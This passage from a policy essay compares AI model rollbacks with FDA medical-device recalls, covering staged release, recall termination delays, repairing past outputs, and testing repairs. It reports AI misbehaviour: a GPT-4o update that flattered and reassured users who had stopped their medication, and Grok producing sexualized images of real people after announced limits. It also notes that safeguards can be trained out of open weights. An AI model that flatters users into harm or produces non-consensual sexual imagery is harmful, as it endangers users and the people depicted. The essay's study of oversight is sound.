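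Warnings work best with honest users. A company that has built a product on faulty weights will probably install a corrected version if it hears about one, much as a hospital installs a software update. The developer can publish a digital fingerprint of the faulty files so that users can check whether theirs match, but this check will miss modified copies, which have different fingerprints. A detailed warning about a dangerous ability may also advertise it to people who would misuse it.

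Cloud providers are another possible point of control. O'Brien and colleagues note that most large-scale AI services run on computers owned by these providers, even when the model is open. A provider could identify the customer behind a harmful service and shut the service down. This is more practical for a model that needs hundreds of chips than for one that runs on a laptop. Providers would also need a way to recognise the model without inspecting everything their customers do.

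The most effective measure is for a developer to offer a model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later, if no serious fault appears. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, releasing progressively larger versions between February and November. Device recalls are most frequent in the first year, so a period of hosted use should catch some faults while a rollback is still possible.

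Hosted use would not reveal what the model can do once someone has trained its safeguards away, so the developer would have to remove them and test the model before publishing the weights. Staged release also delays the benefits of open weights for researchers and small companies. The delay may not be worth it for most models, but a developer should be more certain about a model it cannot recall than about one it can.

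If someone steals a hosted model's weights, the developer can roll back its own service but not the stolen copy. Preparing for a rollback therefore includes protecting the weights.

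## Ending a recall and returning a model to service

FDA terminates a device recall about a year, on average, after the manufacturer completes it. Patients can usually keep using a corrected device in the meantime. If a government takes an AI model offline, users have no access until the order ends, so a delay in ending the order does more damage than a delay in terminating a device recall.

### How FDA closes a recall

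The manufacturer first has to run effectiveness checks, contacting customers by letter, telephone or visit to confirm that they received the recall notice and acted on it. The regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, sets five levels of checking. The manufacturer contacts every customer at level A, between 10% and 100% at level B, 10% at level C, 2% at level D and none at level E.

FDA also asks the manufacturer for regular status reports on how many customers have responded and how much of the product it has recovered. The agency may then run its own audit checks on a sample of customers. These can expose mistakes the manufacturer cannot see, such as a hospital missing from its customer list.

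When a correction takes time, as a software installation may, FDA's manual suggests splitting the audit into checks that customers know about the correction and checks that it has been made. AI developers would need the same two checks, because a customer who has read about a corrected model may still be using the faulty one. If the audit shows that a recall isn't working, FDA can send the manufacturer an "ineffective recall" letter, press for another notice or warn the public itself.

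When a manufacturer thinks it has finished a recall, it asks FDA to terminate it. According to GAO, FDA staff then mark the recall "completed" based on what the manufacturer reports. Before terminating the recall, FDA must review the evidence, and a second FDA office must agree if the recall is Class I. Officials also record the root cause and what the manufacturer has done to prevent a recurrence.

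The legal test for ending a recall, according to FindLaw's *Termination of a recall*, is whether it is "reasonable to assume" that the manufacturer has removed or corrected the product. This test is much more about whether the correction reached the devices than about whether it will keep working.

### Why recalls stay open

Lee and colleagues counted 182 recalls of AI devices, of which 108 (59%) were unresolved when the study ended in November 2024. Twenty of those had been open for more than three years. The study counted a recall as unresolved if FDA had not terminated it. Some manufacturers may have finished their corrections long before, so the figure does not mean that 108 faulty products were still in use.

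GAO measured the delays for all device recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024 and that FDA had since terminated. The last two columns give averages in business days.

| Recall class | Terminated recalls | Start to termination | Completion to termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 98 | 632 | 263 |
| II | 1,252 | 479 | 269 |
| III | 58 | 396 | 248 |

A Class I recall took about two and a half years on average, and roughly two-fifths of that time came after the manufacturer had finished. For the other classes, that share was more than half. The true averages are probably longer, because the table leaves out recalls that were still open. FDA had terminated only 98 of the 350 Class I recalls from those years.

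FDA aims to terminate a recall within three months of its completion. GAO found that FDA missed this goal in 74% of cases, even though GAO counted a termination as late only after 90 business days, which is more than four months.

Officials blamed a shortage of staff. They prioritized the most dangerous recalls and the earliest stages of the process, and told GAO that termination was on the "back burner". That is sensible when staff are short, because a late warning is more likely to kill a patient than a late closing letter. Officials also said that manufacturers sometimes send incomplete information and that finding a root cause can take a long time.

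An open recall can still do harm after the fault is gone. One industry representative told GAO that patients may choose a less helpful treatment because they think the device is still defective. This is plausible, but GAO does not describe a case in which it happened, and manufacturers have their own reasons to want recalls closed.

In April 2026, FDA's public database still listed the Philips heart monitoring recall as "open", 21 months after the misrouting ended. A note explains that "open" means not all products have been corrected or removed. A doctor cannot tell from this whether the program is still missing abnormal rhythms or only some of the follow-up is unfinished. Adding the date the fault stopped would help doctors tell the difference.

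Infant formula recalls have tighter deadlines. The manufacturer must report at least every 14 days until the recall ends, according to the regulations on eCFR, and FDA has 15 days to answer a request for termination, according to CustomsMobile's *Termination of an infant formula recall*.

A government that withdraws an AI model should accept a similar deadline, because 632 business days is longer than most frontier models stay in use. It should also separate the decision to let the model return from the decision to close the case. The model could return to service as soon as the repair passes its tests, while officials keep checking whether the developer has warned its users.

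### Repairing past results

Fixing a device does not correct the results it has already produced. Philips offered to reprocess the affected heart recordings. Under the process described in FDA's notice, each doctor chooses to have all, some or none of their patients' recordings reprocessed, and Philips then posts either a "Delta Summary Report" or a message that nothing has changed.

If reprocessing reveals an urgent event, the report includes it, but Philips does not send an alert through its usual channels. A patient whose doctor chose "none" or never opened the report may not learn of the missed event.

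Philips could offer this because it still had the recordings and because a heart recording usually has a correct reading. A general-purpose model's outputs vary more.

| Output | How to check it again | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer code | Test it and review the parts the faulty version wrote | Which version wrote which changes |
| Decisions, such as refused loans | Rerun the cases and have a person review any that change | The original information, the decision and the version |
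| Personal advice | Warn the user, since a new answer may come too late | The account and dates; the text, to find the most serious cases |

Code is probably the easiest to repair because programmers normally keep a history of their changes. Decisions are harder because a model may answer the same question differently each time, so some decisions would change even without a fault. The company would have to run each case several times with both versions to separate the effect of the fault from ordinary variation.

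The effects of bad advice may be impossible to reverse. The flattering GPT-4o update reassured people even when they said they had stopped taking their medication, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. The software developer Simon Willison told Fortune (2025) that people might make "meaningful life decisions" based on such answers. Restoring the old model doesn't help someone who has already acted on the bad advice, but a message naming the affected dates and suggesting a call to a doctor might.

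To find the people most at risk, a developer needs the text of their conversations, which it may not have kept. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with 30-day retention of traffic, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos Class AI Model* (2026). If a developer deletes all text after 30 days and a fault lasts 34 days, as one in Claude Code did, the text from the first four days is gone by the time the fault is repaired. If the fault lasts two years, as at Philips, only about 4% of the text is left.

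Keeping everything for years would be a poor solution because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and hackers could steal the records or a court could demand them. A developer could keep the account, time and model version of each conversation for a long period and delete the text quickly. It could then suspend deletion for a model version once it has good reason to suspect a fault in that version. The suspension would need a time limit, or a vague suspicion could justify keeping conversations indefinitely.

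### Evidence that a repair works

Before a model returns to service, the developer should be able to reproduce the fault in the old version and show that the same test no longer produces it in the new one. If nobody can reproduce the fault, the new version may pass only because the test doesn't trigger it.

Engineers need long tests to detect intermittent faults. One of the Claude bugs of 2025 initially affected 0.8% of requests. If every request had that chance of failing, a run of 100 requests would show no failure 45% of the time with the bug still present. An engineer would need 373 requests for a 95% chance of seeing the bug at least once.

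A repair can also stop the reported fault but miss close variants of it. In January 2026, after worldwide outrage over sexualized images of real people, X announced new limits on the pictures Grok would produce. Reuters reporters then gave Grok photographs of themselves and asked for sexualized versions, often adding that the person pictured had not consented. Grok complied in 45 of 55 cases and, in a second round later that month, in 29 of 43, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The drop between rounds could be due to chance.

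Grok's public posts had improved, and the main change X announced applied to those posts. The repair may have worked as designed but left the same ability available in private chats. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests, so a broader repair was possible.

The 99% success rate of Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 applies to a single technique, so it is similarly unclear how well the classifier handles variants. Anthropic tries to cover them with a "safety margin" by blocking many requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones. An attacker who gets slightly past the filter then reaches only the harmless requests in the margin. A wider margin also blocks more honest users. To measure how well the margin works, testers should invent new variants after the developer has finished the repair, so that the developer cannot train the filter on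 them.

Repairs can introduce new faults. After the 2021 recall over crumbling foam, Philips replaced the foam in some of its ventilators. In December 2022 it recalled 13,811 of the repaired machines, as described in FDA's *Philips Respironics Recalls Certain Reworked Philips Respironics Trilogy 100/200 and Garbin Ventilators*. The new foam could come loose and block the patient's airflow, and some of the machines still contained debris from the old foam. By early January 2023, FDA had received 82 reports about the two problems, none involving a death. After repairing a model, a developer should therefore test for the original fault and repeat all its release tests, including tests of ordinary usefulness.

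### Outside tests and a gradual return

A company may be too quick to believe that its repair has worked. On November 5, 2025, the driverless taxi company Waymo told the Austin Independent School District in Texas that it had updated its software to stop its cars from illegally passing school buses. The district later wrote to Waymo that it had recorded five more violations since November 5.

Waymo announced a software recall in December. It said its recent fixes were sufficient and refused to suspend service near schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The school district told Education Week (2026) that violations continued after the recall.

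The NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026. In one incident, on January 12, six vehicles in total passed the stopped bus, according to School Bus Fleet. The repair may have made violations rarer without ending them. The district could challenge Waymo's assurances because its bus cameras had recorded the cars. Outside testers of an AI model likewise need to use the repaired model themselves, since a summary of the developer's results would not let them find problems the developer missed.

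Even good tests will miss something, so the model should return in stages. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it might add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try an update before release. Volunteers may not resemble other users, though, and those who enjoy being flattered may not report flattery as a fault.

A small first stage also finds only common faults. Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a day and gives the repaired model 1% of them, or 100,000. A fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 will occur about ten times a day. If one affected user in ten complains, the developer will receive about one complaint a day, which it could easily miss. The developer should keep the first stage going long enough for rare faults to appear, and check a random sample of answers itself.

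A decision to return a model to service should include a date for reviewing that decision. Indonesia relied on a written commitment from X when it restored access to Grok. According to Nairametrics (2026), an official called the commitment "the basis for the evaluation, not the end of the monitoring process" and said the ministry could cut access again. He spoke on January 31, three days after Reuters finished its second round of tests. The reporters were in the United States and Britain, so Indonesian users may have had stricter limits, but a written commitment is still weaker evidence than a test.

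A review date would also help developers. Bove described the settlement that brought back Fable 5 as a "fragile truce". With a fixed date and published criteria, Anthropic and its customers would have known when the government would review the model again and what it would look for.

### Clearances that expire

Lee and colleagues propose that clearances lapse without confirmatory data, which would build a review into the original permission. A manufacturer could no longer sell a device indefinitely without finding out how well it works on patients, and FDA would not have to prove that the device was dangerous before asking for evidence.

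The drawbacks would be considerable. By the paper's own estimate, about 92% of AI devices have not been recalled after five years, so most of the new studies would be of devices that are never recalled. The studies could still be worthwhile, because some faults may go unnoticed without them. But a small company might not be able to pay for a study, and a hospital could lose a useful program because of a missed deadline.

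FDA would also need more reviewers. If the rule covered all roughly 1,600 devices on its list and clearances lasted two years, the agency would have to review about 800 renewals a year. It oversees about 900 device recalls a year and already closes most of them late.

Some of these problems are avoidable. FDA could apply the rule only to devices whose public summaries report no clinical study, which were 44% of those Windecker and colleagues examined. When a clearance expires, FDA could stop new sales but let existing customers keep the device unless there is evidence of danger. The clearance should continue if the manufacturer sends its data on time and FDA is late in reviewing it.

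An expiring permission would be the best way to return a frontier model to service after a withdrawal. The model could return for 60 days, during which the developer would have to show that the repaired safeguard was working in real use. This would cost less than a clinical study because a developer can collect much of the data automatically.

The FRONTIER Act takes the opposite approach. Under the bill, a provisional restriction expires after 45 days, and the model returns to full service unless the government makes a further finding. This favours the developer if the evidence is still unclear by then, whereas a permission that expires favours caution. Congress could combine the two approaches by making the model's return provisional when the restriction expires, with outside testing and a limited number of users.

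Businesses would hesitate to build on a model that might disappear after 60 days. The regulator would therefore have to decide weeks before the permission ran out, so that customers had time to move to a fallback model if the answer was no.
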